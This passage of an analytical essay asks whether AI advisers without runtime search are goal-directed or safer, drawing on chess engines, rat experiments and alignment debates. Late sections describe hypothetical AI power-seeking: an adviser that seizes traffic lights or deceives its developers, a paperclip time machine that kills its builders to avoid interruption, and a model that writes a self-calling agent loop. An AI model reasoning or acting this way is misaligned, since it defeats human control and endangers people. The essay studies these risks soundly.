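| Adapts when its actions have different effects | Yes, if it has the new rules | No | No | Often, if someone tells it |

### The table that talks

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligence depends on more than how a system behaves. He described a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence it seemed to show belonged to its programmers.

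The table of best chess moves is like this machine but much smaller, and part of it exists. Programmers have computed the results of all chess endings with up to seven pieces by working backwards from checkmate, much as one fills in the table of towns backwards from F. The files take up about 18 terabytes. A program can use them to play those endings perfectly just by looking up the result of each legal move. The full game has more than 10⁴⁴ positions, which is too many to ever store.

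Block's machine passes more of the tests than the chess table does. Its stored conversations include some in which a person mentions a closed road, so it also adapts when told that actions have different effects. Only a definition based on a system's internal workings, like the one from Hubinger and colleagues, can exclude every table, however large.

Many people think the lookup table refutes the behavioural definitions, because it seems absurd that a list could want something. A common reply is that the table couldn't exist. An hour of conversation can go in so many ways that the list wouldn't fit into the observable universe, so any real system that passes the test must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers. This reply rules out the table, but it doesn't show that a real system must search. A chess network with 191 million parameters has to compress what it learned, but general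 rules can provide the compression, as they did in Chapman's program for copying stacks of blocks.

The behavioural definitions are also partly right about the table, because an opponent will lose to it just as surely as to an engine that searches, and how the moves arise makes no difference to predicting the game. The difference shows up only when conditions change beyond those the table covers, and the most informative change is to the goal itself.

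### Rats that keep pressing the lever

Animal psychologists have used changed goals to study behaviour since the early 1980s. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The researchers then made one food repellent by pairing it with injections that caused nausea. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing.

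Rats that had come to dislike the food they used to earn by pressing a lever pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. No pellets came during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing now led to something disgusting. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever gives this food and that this food is bad. Psychologists call this method *outcome devaluation* and describe actions that pass the test as goal-directed.

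Adams reported the following year that training can remove this sensitivity. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as before, out of habit. Later attempts to produce habits through long training have had mixed results, especially in people, so the distinction between goal-directed actions and habits is better supported than the claim that practice alone turns one into the other.

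Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan modeled the distinction computationally in 2005. In their model, an animal can value an action in two ways. It can search through a tree of the action's likely consequences, using what it knows about its world, or it can use a stored value learned from past rewards. When a food becomes repellent, the tree search immediately gives a lower value to the action that leads to it, because the search includes the bad outcome. The stored value stays high until the animal takes the action and experiences the result.

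The model assumes that the brain relies on either the tree search or the stored values, depending on which estimate is more certain. Early in training, the tree search is more certain because it can use a single observation in many calculations, while stored values need many repetitions to become accurate. With more experience, the stored values improve and eventually become more certain than the tree search, which still makes errors because it can't follow every branch. The model predicts that actions close to the reward, such as going to the food tray, should stay goal-directed for longer because they need only a short search.

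By this standard, goal-directedness is a property of a particular action, so the same rat can press the lever out of habit and then walk to the tray to get the food. The standard also closely matches the distinction between direct optimization and amortization. The table of towns is a habit in this sense, because if the driver's friend moves from F to B, the row for A still sends her to C.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an animal or a program searched, however. Dayan had described an alternative in 1993, in which a system stores how often each action leads to each later situation, separately from how good those situations are. The value of an action is then

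Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · R(s′)

where M is the stored expectation of ending up in s′ and R is the present value of being there. If R changes for one outcome, the system gets new values for all its actions from a simple sum, without working through any consequences. What it can't handle so easily is a change in what leads to what, since M would be out of date.

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson made a similar distinction in 1990, arguing that an action is goal-directed if it depends both on what the animal knows about the action's effects and on how much it wants the result. Devaluation tests whether the action depends on the wanting, while the definition from Kenton and colleagues mainly tests whether it depends on the knowledge, so a system can pass one test and fail the other.

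### Chess played to lose

A devaluation test for a chess program changes its goal from winning to getting checkmated. A program that searches to the end of the game needs only a new scoring rule, with +1 for a loss and −1 for a win, and can still use its model of how the pieces move.

Real engines have more of the old goal built in. Leela stops its search long before the end of most games and relies on a value estimate, which predicts the result when both sides are trying to win. Negating this estimate only partly works. If both players are trying to lose, each must force an unwilling opponent to give checkmate, which usually takes a large advantage in pieces. Positions that look winning in ordinary chess can therefore be good for a player who wants to be mated. Leela's prior would also keep directing the search towards the wrong moves. With enough simulations, the engine could overcome both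 problems near the end of a game, but it would play the opening badly.

The policy network alone has no scoring rule to change. Having it play its least probable move would lose quickly against an opponent who is trying to win. The action-value network of Ruoss and colleagues could lose more systematically by picking the move with the lowest win percentage. This is no less goal-directed than playing to win under MacDermott and colleagues' score, since a policy that reliably gets the worst result isn't doing so by accident either. But reversing a ranking gives only one new goal, losing, and a weak version of it, since it doesn't help if the opponent is also trying to lose. It also doesn't help if the new goal is to move the king to the far side of the board.

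For goals like those, the network must be retrained, which took days even for Braun's small program, whereas a plain search needs only one changed line of code.

In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Beren Millidge discusses how hard it can be to give a trained system a new goal. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Millidge points out that many trained systems lack the separate parts people often picture, where one part predicts consequences, another ranks them and a third finds the best plan. In a system with those parts, the ranking is easy to replace. But a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another, because the reward has shaped every part of it. If the system learned about the world only through that reward, it may never have learned facts that matter for other goals, and nobody can recover them from it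 afterwards.

Developers accept this to save computation, and because a system that will do only one job doesn't need other abilities. A flexible system has to store information that is useless for its present goal in case it is given a different one. He therefore sees complete separation of goals and abilities as one end of a trade-off, not as the normal case or an ideal. The chess examples support this view, including the complete engine, which is more flexible than its policy alone but much less flexible than a search without learned parts.

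### Policies that take the goal as input

Developers can also include the goal in the question by using a *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), where g is the goal. They can train it on records of past behaviour by treating the situation each record later reached as the goal, and the earlier actions as correct for reaching it. A trip that was supposed to end in F but ended in B becomes an example of how to get to B.

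For the six towns, a table with a row for every combination of starting point and destination needs 30 rows instead of five. When the driver's friend moves to B, the driver looks up the row for A to B, which gives the direct road. This policy passes the devaluation test for any destination in the table without searching at runtime. As Millidge would expect, this flexibility requires a larger table, prepared in advance.

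Like the smaller table, this one goes out of date when a road closes. It also fails if the driver has a goal that the table has no row for, such as taking the fastest route to F that avoids D. A search can exclude D and find A–C–E–F, which takes 105 minutes.

Language models can be given a new goal without any change to their parameters, because they take goals as ordinary sentences. Someone can ask for the fastest route, the most scenic one or one that avoids D. A capable model asked to lose at chess will at least try to give its pieces away. In this respect, language models clearly pass the test of a changed goal, unlike Leela's policy network.

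How much this shows depends on how new the goal is. A model that has seen many requests for scenic routes may have learned a separate habit for them, just as the 30-row table has a separate row for each destination. The convincing cases are goals that training is unlikely to have covered, and for those the quality of the answer has to be measured. Persistence is also poor evidence of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues note that one of their tests, which counts how often a model repeats a measurement, can't distinguish deliberate effort from habit, since language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output.

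A policy that follows instructions is hard to score because it isn't obvious which outcome it pursues. Suppose a mouse is told "left" or "right" with equal probability and always obeys. If the observer considers only where the mouse ends up, assuming that it prefers one side predicts its movements no better than chance, so its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is zero. If the outcome also includes the instruction, the objective "be on the side that the instruction names" predicts every move, and the MEG is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues say that one can fully appreciate the goal-directedness of such systems only by including the instruction.

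They also prove that if a system affects a final outcome only through certain intermediate variables, it must score at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. An adviser affects the driver's arrival in F only through the roads she takes. Given her starting point, an adviser that appears to aim at her arrival will therefore appear to aim at least as strongly at her choice of roads. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether an adviser serves the driver's purpose or aims only to put her on those roads.

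### Asking about X and asking about Y

The same ambiguity led to a disagreement about Soares's post. He went beyond a definition and claimed that the ability to carry out long projects and the tendency to want things are "more-or-less the same fact". He argued that the world keeps producing surprises, so a system that completes a long project must return to its target after each one. He thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to become good at such projects without also coming to want things more.

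The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the discussion under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He thought a system could give good answers about how to get as much X as possible without it being clear that the system wants X, or anything else, in the sense that matters for AI risk. He proposed asking the same system about Y. If it answers equally well, it may just be good at working out which actions have which consequences.

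Another participant cited an earlier comment by Soares, who argued that the world is too complicated for a complete plan, which would need a branch for every possible surprise. Similarly, nobody can write a program that lists at the start of a chess game which moves to play. For a hard enough project, an adviser could therefore only give up, recommend running some other reasoner that responds to events as they happen, or ask for constant updates and give one instruction at a time. Soares thought that calling the adviser an oracle in the last case only makes people feel safer.

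But several participants pointed out that people can ask for advice again whenever something changes. Leela's policy network works this way, since it gets the new position after every move. Someone who asks an adviser at every step can complete a long project even if the adviser aims only to answer the current question well. One participant described a way to train for this, in which a person reviews each hour of an AI's work and rates how much it seems to help with a six-month project. The AI might learn to do what the reviewer approves of without having the project's success as a goal. It might also do worse than an AI trained on the final result, as the participant acknowledged.

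Soares's definition fits the driver and the adviser together, since the pair keeps heading for F whatever happens to the roads. A defender of his view in the thread said it also fits language models with suitable prompts and supporting software, so on this account these systems already want things to a modest degree.

Christiano replied that this kind of wanting doesn't support the usual arguments about risk. If a system wants X only when a prompt tells it to pursue X, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Those arguments concern wants that people can't control or test. He called it a sleight of hand to establish wanting in the weak sense and then draw conclusions that need the strong one. The defender answered that whether people can control or detect a want is a separate question and shouldn't be part of the definition of wanting.

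Both views are partly right. If a rat stops pressing a lever when its food becomes repellent, that shows it was pressing for the food. Similarly, if an adviser gives different directions when the destination changes, that shows its answer depends on the goal. But the rat's hunger exists before the experiment and remains afterwards, whereas the adviser's goal comes from the question and may not outlast it. So the adviser's answers can be goal-directed even if it has no goal that lasts from one question to the next.

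This also suggests a way to find a lasting goal. Suppose drivers ask for the fastest route, the most scenic one and the one with the least traffic, and the adviser always sends them past the same petrol station, even when better routes don't go near it. Because that outcome doesn't depend on the request, the MEG with respect to where drivers end up would be above zero even without including their instructions. That would be evidence that the adviser has a goal of its own. The test works equally well whether the adviser searches, follows a learned policy or reads from a table, but it can miss a goal that nobody thinks to measure or one that affects the advice only in rare situations.

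Christiano expected that systems which get high reward in many different contexts would tend to want reward itself, or something that consistently went along with it during training. He thought such lasting goals would become more likely as systems became more competent.

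## Training as the place where the search happens

If an adviser has a lasting goal that none of its users asked for, the goal most likely came from training, as its skill did. So a defender of the old argument can grant that Leela's policy network picks a move without comparing outcomes, and reply that amortization moved the search into training rather than removing it.

This is plainly true of the table of six towns, since somebody filled it in by working backwards from F. It is less clear what the reply shows about the table.

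### The cat and the time machine

Yudkowsky gave a version of the reply in his 2021 conversation with Ngo, when they discussed which part of a cat does the searching as it catches a mouse. He said that cats don't obviously imagine plans as people do. But failing to catch a mouse may adjust little bits of a cat's brain all over, and the cat later looks up the adjusted patterns. Although none of these lookups involves an obvious search, they all point towards catching the mouse because earlier failures pushed them that way. Yudkowsky conceded that this makes it harder to find a cat's goal-seeking parts by looking for the parts that search.

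Yudkowsky also wanted to separate the danger of AI from the idea of a mind. He used to ask people to picture an AI that maximizes paperclips as a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips. The idea came from a story he never published, in which time travel has to leave history consistent. The loop ends up killing the people who built the machine, without anyone planning their deaths, because they would have interrupted it if they had lived. He concluded that the danger comes from a search "being strong and effective at all", however it works.

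The time machine shows that something could be dangerous without thinking, but it is a poor model of the cat. It selects each output by what that output will cause, whereas the cat's reactions were selected by what similar reactions did to earlier mice. If a new mouse behaves like the old ones, the difference doesn't matter. If it behaves in a new way, the cat may pounce in the wrong place, while the time machine would still select an output that leads to paperclips. In terms of the two formulas, the time machine is a direct optimizer with a perfect Q, and the cat is an amortized policy. A policy would be as dangerous as the time machine only if its training selected answers for the present case about as well as the time machine does.

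### Searches that label the data

The shift of search from runtime to training is easiest to trace when a search program labels the examples. Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks on 15.3 billion move ratings, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days, or 24 years, to produce. Rating every move in one position takes as long as choosing one move by the same method. The data contains about 530 million positions, so a network has to choose about 530 million moves, or play roughly 13 million games, before it saves as much search time as the labelling took. This estimate excludes the computation needed to train and run the network.

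Some of the search happened even earlier. Stockfish evaluates positions with its own small network, which its developers trained on ratings from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human players' rules of thumb.

A network trained on such labels learns the labelling program's objective, here the win percentage, along with its errors. Ruoss and colleagues think the method is unlikely to produce a player much better than the labelling program.

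Not every search can be moved in this way. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes attempts to teach language models to solve cryptarithms, puzzles that replace the digits of a sum with other symbols. Solving them involves trying out digits for the symbols and backtracking from dead ends. Training on written records of this search failed with every model. In fourteen rounds of training, the error on the examples fell as low as it could go, but when the models wrote their own solutions, they imitated the form of a search and then gave an answer that didn't follow from it.

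According to the paper, no chain of forward reasoning leads to the hidden digits. A written record contains the right guess, but nothing earlier in the text shows why it was right, so a model can learn only the form. A model could still memorize the finite set of possibilities, much like a lookup table. In chess, by contrast, the position contains many clues to which move is good.

### A teacher that improves with its student

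A network that copies a fixed program soon runs out of things to learn from it. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) avoided this with *expert iteration*, in which a fast network (the "apprentice") learns from a slow tree search (the "expert") and then guides the expert's next searches. They developed this method independently of the similar one in AlphaGo Zero. The apprentice plays the training games alone, and the expert searches only from positions taken from those games, whereas in AlphaZero the search itself plays the games.

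They tested the parts separately on 9×9 Hex. They first trained an apprentice on the moves of a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The apprentice then won 87 of 162 games against that tree search without doing any search itself. The researchers had added 300,000 training positions from the apprentice's own play so that it would learn about situations it actually reached, and these raised its strength by 120 Elo points.

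When this apprentice guided the tree search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. So a policy without search can beat the searches used to train its predecessors, though each apprentice still learns from a search.

Those searches take up most of the running time. In Braun's small chess project, training involved an estimated 100 billion simulations, or about 16,000 for each of the network's parameters. The network can't contain a record of all of them, so it keeps whatever regularities helped it predict the results.

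In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano proposed using the same kind of loop for questions that have no scoring rule. He would replace the tree search with any process that calls a policy many times and gets a better answer than a single call would, a step he called *amplification*. Distillation then trains the policy to give the better answer directly, and the cycle repeats.

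Suppose a model has learned only the nine roads between the six towns. Someone who wants to get from A to D asks it about each town on the way and compares 80 minutes through B with 60 through C. The same method gives 35 minutes from D to F, through E. The model then learns to give both answers in one step. In the next round, a person can combine them into the 95-minute route from A to F without considering individual roads.

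*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presented iterated amplification as a way to build a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. According to OpenAI, where all three worked at the time, people would help split up the tasks during training, and the final system would solve large tasks without human help. Expert iteration, by contrast, needs an existing training signal.

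This is also the proposal's weak point. A reader of Christiano's 2017 post commented that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, even if both sides play badly, and that the result checks the policy against reality. Someone replied, agreeing that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this respect. The driving times provide the same check in the example with the towns. If the question is whether to change careers, the loop has only the judgement of the people and models that split up the question and combine the answers, so it can keep reinforcing their mistakes.

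### Trial and error

Training can also find good answers without any planner, by making the policy's higher-scoring attempts more probable, as in the second stage of instruction tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes four replies to one question and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on each reply's *advantage*:

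advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the advantages are roughly +0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and +0.9. Training makes the first and last replies more likely and the other two less likely, including the third, which earned half the reward.

This generates candidates and compares them by their results, so it is a search spread over all of training. It is more like the cat's search than a chess engine's, because no step identifies why an attempt failed. It also depends on the policy sometimes finding a good answer by chance.

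Anthony and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly, starting from the same Hex network. Expert iteration learned faster and played better than REINFORCE, a standard trial-and-error method. They think the tree search helped because it considers several replies to every move, so the network doesn't learn plans that work only against its current opponent. The kind of search used in training therefore affects the kind of policy it produces.

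The lessons of trial and error are usually stored in a network's parameters. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) put them into words instead. They had GPT-5.4-mini attempt 35 to 50 practice tasks in each of four domains with its reasoning mode off. A coding agent studied the records of these attempts and wrote 40 to 130 lines of advice, which the researchers added to the model's instructions for new tasks.

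One new task was to put a cool tomato in the microwave. Without the advice, the model put the tomato straight in and then looked around twenty times in a row, waiting for a signal that it had finished. The advice included a rule that "cool" means using the fridge first, and with it the model completed the task. The success rates were:

| Tasks | No reasoning | No reasoning, with advice | With reasoning |
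|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 56.7% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Retail service | 32.5% | 40.8% | 35.0% |
| Spreadsheets | 44.7% | 56.0% | 61.3% |
| Telecom support | 19.2% | 33.3% | 45.0% |

Singh and colleagues describe reasoning as a deep search within one case, repeated for every case, and the advice as a wide search across many cases, done once for a dollar or two per domain. Some of that reasoning is search only in a loose sense, and Claude Sonnet 5, the model that wrote the advice, may have added knowledge of its own. But the pattern makes sense. Rules about fridges apply to every kitchen in the test, so the model doesn't need to work them out again. A telecom problem can depend on which line a customer has and what she has just switched off, and rules written beforehand can't include those details. Only the work that different cases share can move into training.

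### Rewarded for results or trained on human advice

Suppose two advisers give directions in the six towns. One learned by trial and error, with a reward for short journeys, and the other learned to imitate the recorded advice of human dispatchers. Both may send a driver in A to C. Training selected that answer for the first adviser because drivers who went to C arrived sooner, and for the second because the dispatchers gave it. The second adviser's training didn't use arrival times.

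The rewarded adviser's objective comes from what the reward measured. If the developers use drivers' ratings instead of arrival times, training favours advice that drivers like. Ngo raised this problem in 2021 when he tried to guess how Yudkowsky would answer a question about planners. His guess was that feedback on plans selects for plans that get good feedback, which may not be good plans. But this adviser can outperform every human dispatcher, because people can recognise a quick journey without knowing the best route.

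An imitator gets its objectives from the people it imitates. The dispatchers wanted drivers to arrive, so advice like theirs usually serves that purpose, along with any others the dispatchers had. Cohen and Hutter (2025) build on this difference between imitators and reward learners in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that an imitator selects actions by whether a person would take them, whereas a reward learner might understand perfectly well what people want without selecting its actions on that basis.

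An imitator can sometimes do better than the people it imitates by giving their most common answer every time, which amounts to a majority vote. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that an imitator can't do better than the best of them if it reproduces the exact mixture of their choices, because its average result is then the average of theirs.

Zhang and colleagues trained three chess networks on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. When the networks nearly always played their most probable move, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third did not exceed the players it learned from. Weak players blunder in different ways, so playing the most probable move is like taking a vote among them, which removes many of their blunders. The researchers think the third set of players was not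 varied enough for this to help.

The vote removes only mistakes that most people don't make. If 60% of the dispatchers correctly say C and the rest say B, journeys average 97 minutes with an imitator that copies the mixture and 95 with one that follows the majority. If 60% say B instead, perhaps because that road is shorter, journeys average 98 minutes with the first imitator and 100 with the second. An adviser trained on results would find the better road in either case.

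Most advisers in use mix the two types. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models of the time as reward-trained agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. This penalty is the β term in the instruction-tuning formula. A recommendation from such a model may come from the people who wrote the training text, from the reward, or from both, and the user can't tell which.

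### Selected answers and dangerous structure

All these kinds of training fit the weak claim. The argument about advisers also needs the premise that the search left the dangerous structure in the adviser.

Yudkowsky expected this because hard problems contain many smaller ones, and the easiest way to solve them all is with patterns that fit together and carry over from one to the next. He thought most search processes would find such patterns before they found a separate solution for every part. In his example, human evolution favored ancestors who were better at chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. The abilities that evolved for those purposes turned out to be enough to build nuclear power plants, which evolution had never selected for.

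That is good evidence that selection can produce a general planner. But evolution also produced the beaver, Yudkowsky's own example of a builder with specialised abilities and no general ones, so knowing that selection produced a system isn't enough to tell whether it is a general planner. Yudkowsky said that the outcome depends on how hard one optimizes. He suspected that even a great deal of ordinary training on large transformers wouldn't produce a general planner, but allowed that he could be wrong. Developers have since added large amounts of reward training, so today's models are not a clean test of his guess.

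Imitation might pass on the structure more directly. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible network that learns to reproduce them should end up with something like a planner. The copy may be slightly wrong in a way that matters. For example, a person might plan only a few weeks ahead, while the network learns to plan without that limit. Krueger is quite uncertain about this and notes that an approximate copy might be good enough.

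Cohen and Hutter reply that nobody in the training data behaves like an unlimited planner. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper doesn't first take over the world to make sure it's right. A network with the wrong kind of planner would therefore predict people badly, and training would correct it. This argument is convincing for a very accurate imitator, but a less accurate one could still go wrong in situations its data hardly covers, because training has had little opportunity to correct it there.

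Cohen and Hutter also answer a broader argument, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, that an imitator able to simulate people's reasoning about means and ends must contain such reasoning, and that this part would pursue its own ends. They point out that a planning routine has to be given a goal, a list of actions and a model of their effects. A routine that works out which emails would get a batch of computers manufactured produces no computers until something sends the emails. They don't deny that the imitator contains the routine, so on their account training may well leave an adviser with the ability to plan. But the argument holds only if the adviser also uses that ability to choose its own outputs for their effects on the world, which doesn't follow from having the ability.

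### A claim that almost everything satisfies

A more basic objection to the weak claim is that it applies to too many things. Bread recipes come from centuries of trial and error, and proverbs, traffic rules and the beaver's instinct to dam streams are also products of selection. If any past selection counts, including evolution and culture, then the claim is true of a cookbook, and we learn little from it about an AI system that someone is about to ask for advice.

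This objection is fair if the claim is only that some search took place. But Yudkowsky's remark about the cat suggests a better version of the claim. He said that if failing to catch a mouse doesn't change the cat's visual cortex, then the visual cortex isn't part of the loop that aims at mice. Similarly, we can ask which failures would have changed an adviser's answer.

Training would have changed the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues if it preferred a move that Stockfish rated badly, but not if it preferred a slow win to a fast one, because the labels gave every forced mate the same 100%. Someone who knew this could have predicted that the network would be slow to finish won games, but knowing only that it doesn't search wouldn't have helped. Similarly, an adviser that learned from users' ratings should tend to please its users, and one that learned from dispatchers should repeat the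 mistakes that most dispatchers make.

This version of the claim can also be false. Suppose developers train a model to predict whether the coast road will flood, using only data on past weather and floods. A driver may rely on its forecasts every evening, but late arrivals never changed them, so training did not select them for getting her home.

Even the better version explains less as questions become less familiar. Training selected answers for the cases it covered, and if an adviser does well on similar cases, that selection mostly explains why. If the adviser also gives good directions on a map unlike any it was trained on, training must have given it either a rule that happens to carry over or a way of searching the new map. Knowing that its earlier answers were selected doesn't tell us which.

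## Whether an adviser without runtime search is safer

According to the third premise of the argument about advisers, a system that searches for high-scoring actions has the structure that makes agents dangerous. The premise doesn't apply to an adviser that answers without searching, but such an adviser could still be dangerous for other reasons. The claim that it is safer needs a separate argument, and Beren Millidge has made one.

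### Staying close to the training data

In *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Millidge points out that a planner with enough time can search to any depth, so its behaviour can end up arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized policy can only extend the patterns it learned in training, and he thinks current networks almost certainly can't extend them arbitrarily far.

His example is asking a future language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI. The model has learned to imitate internet text, which includes people's guesses about what such a book would say but no textbooks from 2100. A better model would therefore only imitate those guesses better. It could find the true solution only by generalizing wrongly, which should happen less often as models improve.

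Millidge also expects that a planner given more computing power may find stranger plans, while an amortized policy will only model its data more accurately. If unsafe behaviour is very unlikely in the data, a more accurate model should therefore be safer. He expects the gains in accuracy to follow a power law, as they do for other generative models. With an exponent of 0.05, for instance, halving the error would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. Such slow, regular gains would let developers forecast what a larger model will do, and would make sudden jumps in ability unlikely.

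The safety of an unlimited planner depends entirely on its reward function, but developers of an amortized policy can also choose its training data. Millidge thinks this might let them instil a rough sense of human values.

The textbook argument holds for a model that only imitates, but training on rewards can move a policy far from its data. The formula for the best policy after instruction tuning multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward. A reply that starts with a probability of one in a million becomes as likely as all the others together once its reward exceeds theirs by 13.8β, because e^13.8 is about a million. AlphaGo Zero's network became strong at Go without training on any human games. A policy therefore stays close to what its training explored, which may be far from anything people do.

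A learned policy still offers some protection, because developers can look for strange behaviour during training, before anyone relies on it, whereas a planner may first produce its strangest plan when it is already in use.

Internet text includes a great deal of fraud, flattery and revenge, so it is hard to make unsafe behaviour unlikely in it. Even very rare behaviour matters when a model has many users. If one answer in ten million is seriously harmful, a model that gives a hundred million answers a day will give about ten seriously harmful ones.

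Forecasts based on power laws are also limited, because power laws describe average error, and a particular ability can appear quite suddenly while the average improves smoothly. For example, if a plan has 50 steps and fails when any of them is wrong, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% raises the share of plans that succeed from 0.5% to about 60%.

### Learning the wrong rule

Millidge considers the main risk to be misgeneralization, in which a policy gives too much probability to dangerous behaviour that an accurate model of the data would rate as unlikely. As a harmless example, suppose that the fastest road was also the widest on every map in an adviser's training, and the adviser learned to recommend wide roads. On a new map where the widest road goes around a mountain, the adviser will confidently send drivers the long way.

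A search whose objective mistakenly rewarded width would do worse, because it would look through the whole map for the route with the widest roads, even if that took the driver through another country. The policy only tends to prefer wide roads at junctions like those it has seen. Search tends to exploit errors in its objective, as Amos warned, so Millidge's case is strong on this point. It is less reassuring when somebody else is searching for the policy's mistakes, as the attackers who beat KataGo did.

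A policy can also do harm without behaving unusually. Suppose an adviser always tells people to shelter in the basement during a storm. If a storm brings a flood, that advice is dangerous, but a check for unusual behaviour wouldn't catch it because the adviser is acting just as it did in training. A planner with a good model of floods would predict the danger, so in some new situations the system that searches is safer.

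### A dial for thinking

In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky mentioned another difference between planners and language models like GPT-3. Nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as one can with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns for itself how its games work. He expected the AI that kills everyone to be one that becomes more dangerous when somebody runs its loops for longer, on more processors.

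Some language models now have an adjustable effort setting. In late 2025, Anthropic offered it as a test feature for Claude Opus 4.5 only, according to LiteLLM's *Anthropic Effort Parameter*. In 2026, Anthropic's *Effort* lists 17 models with the setting, and the newest have five levels. Anthropic recommends the second highest level for long tasks that may use millions of tokens, and the highest has no limit on token use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels with the same names.

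Some of the most capable models no longer have a setting for answering without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra doesn't have one, though OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists several cheaper models that do. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* says users can't turn thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2. In tests described in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort and above. Someone who wants an adviser that never reasons first may have to choose a weaker model.

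Yudkowsky's contrast is therefore out of date, but a language model's effort setting differs from MuZero's number of simulations. More simulations always give MuZero a larger tree of moves to compare. Higher effort makes a language model write more and use more tools, and the additional text may compare plans, check facts or work through a long calculation. The model has also learned to respond to the effort setting. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and its models still think about hard enough problems at low effort.

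Anthropic finds that Fable 5.2 gets most of the improvement from higher effort by the middle level, and the highest level often adds little to the one below it. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, often did better at low effort than its predecessors did near the top of their range. On this evidence, a new round of training changes what a model can do more than raising its effort level does.

The ability to increase computation at runtime still weakens Millidge's case when an adviser reasons in writing, because the extra computation can lead it to plans that a single forward pass would not produce. But developers can also reduce that computation. Yudkowsky himself listed limiting some internal parameter, and raising it no further than a task needs, among the obvious ways to reduce danger, though he didn't think such measures would make a powerful system safe.

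Joe Carlsmith agreed that a system is considerably more worrying if someone can improve it by changing one number. He considered this separate from whether the system plans, since a network could contain a planner whose depth nobody knows how to adjust.

### Noticing that power would help

Money, influence and staying switched on would help with almost any goal, which is one reason to expect AI systems to seek power. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*, and Carlsmith told Garfinkel that it was his central reason for caring about planning. In his view, the argument makes the most sense if a system simulates consequences, because it can then notice that power would help and act on that. Loose planning is enough, so the argument could apply to a network that looks ahead within a forward pass.

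Suppose an adviser's goal is for drivers to have short journeys. If it simulates the results of different recommendations, it may find that journeys would be shorter if the city let it control the traffic lights. It could then recommend this even if traffic lights never came up in training. An adviser that doesn't simulate results would recommend this only if training had favoured something similar.

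Carlsmith conceded that this can happen, because training could produce fixed habits that favour power. He called such habits "sphex-ish", after a wasp famous for repeating its routine when there is no point. For example, if requests for more data usually led to better ratings, an adviser might learn to ask for more access in every situation. But he imagined power-seeking AI systems as working out that seeking power would help them.

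The two possibilities call for different tests. A habit of asking for access should already be visible in training and should persist when access is useless, so researchers can test for it by varying whether access helps. Power-seeking that results from simulation may come without warning. Carlsmith described developers whose planning systems had never sought power until they trained one that could run better simulations. On some inputs, the new system calculates that power would be useful and either takes it or starts deceiving the developers.

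An adviser without search is safer in this respect, but the advantage is smaller for language models than for chess networks. Human writing contains many accounts of how people gained influence, and a model can learn to recommend the same steps without simulating where they lead. Carlsmith also said he was surprised by how much systems seem able to do without planning.

### An adviser that recommends an agent

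An adviser that doesn't search can still recommend a program that does. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, published in 2022 by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, illustrates this with a story about a developer who has made an extremely capable text predictor. The predictor has no wants, memory or conception of itself, and at a time it can do only about as much thinking as a human does in ten seconds.

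A developer asks a model how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that would ask it for a list of ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each one, and run the code. The developer reads the program and decides not to run it.

Veedrac then imagines that the developer had run the program. It might have crashed or placed a great many orders. But the model's answers might also have included improvements to the program, such as tracking the remaining time or saving results for other copies to use. The best-organised copies could then have shut down the others and grown into a powerful system for getting paperclips, still using the same model.

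Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, since this makes dangerous methods available. An agent is just an effective way to use that ability, and a few crude scripts that repeatedly call a model are enough to make one. A rule against the model calling itself wouldn't help much, because the model could recommend calling a different one.

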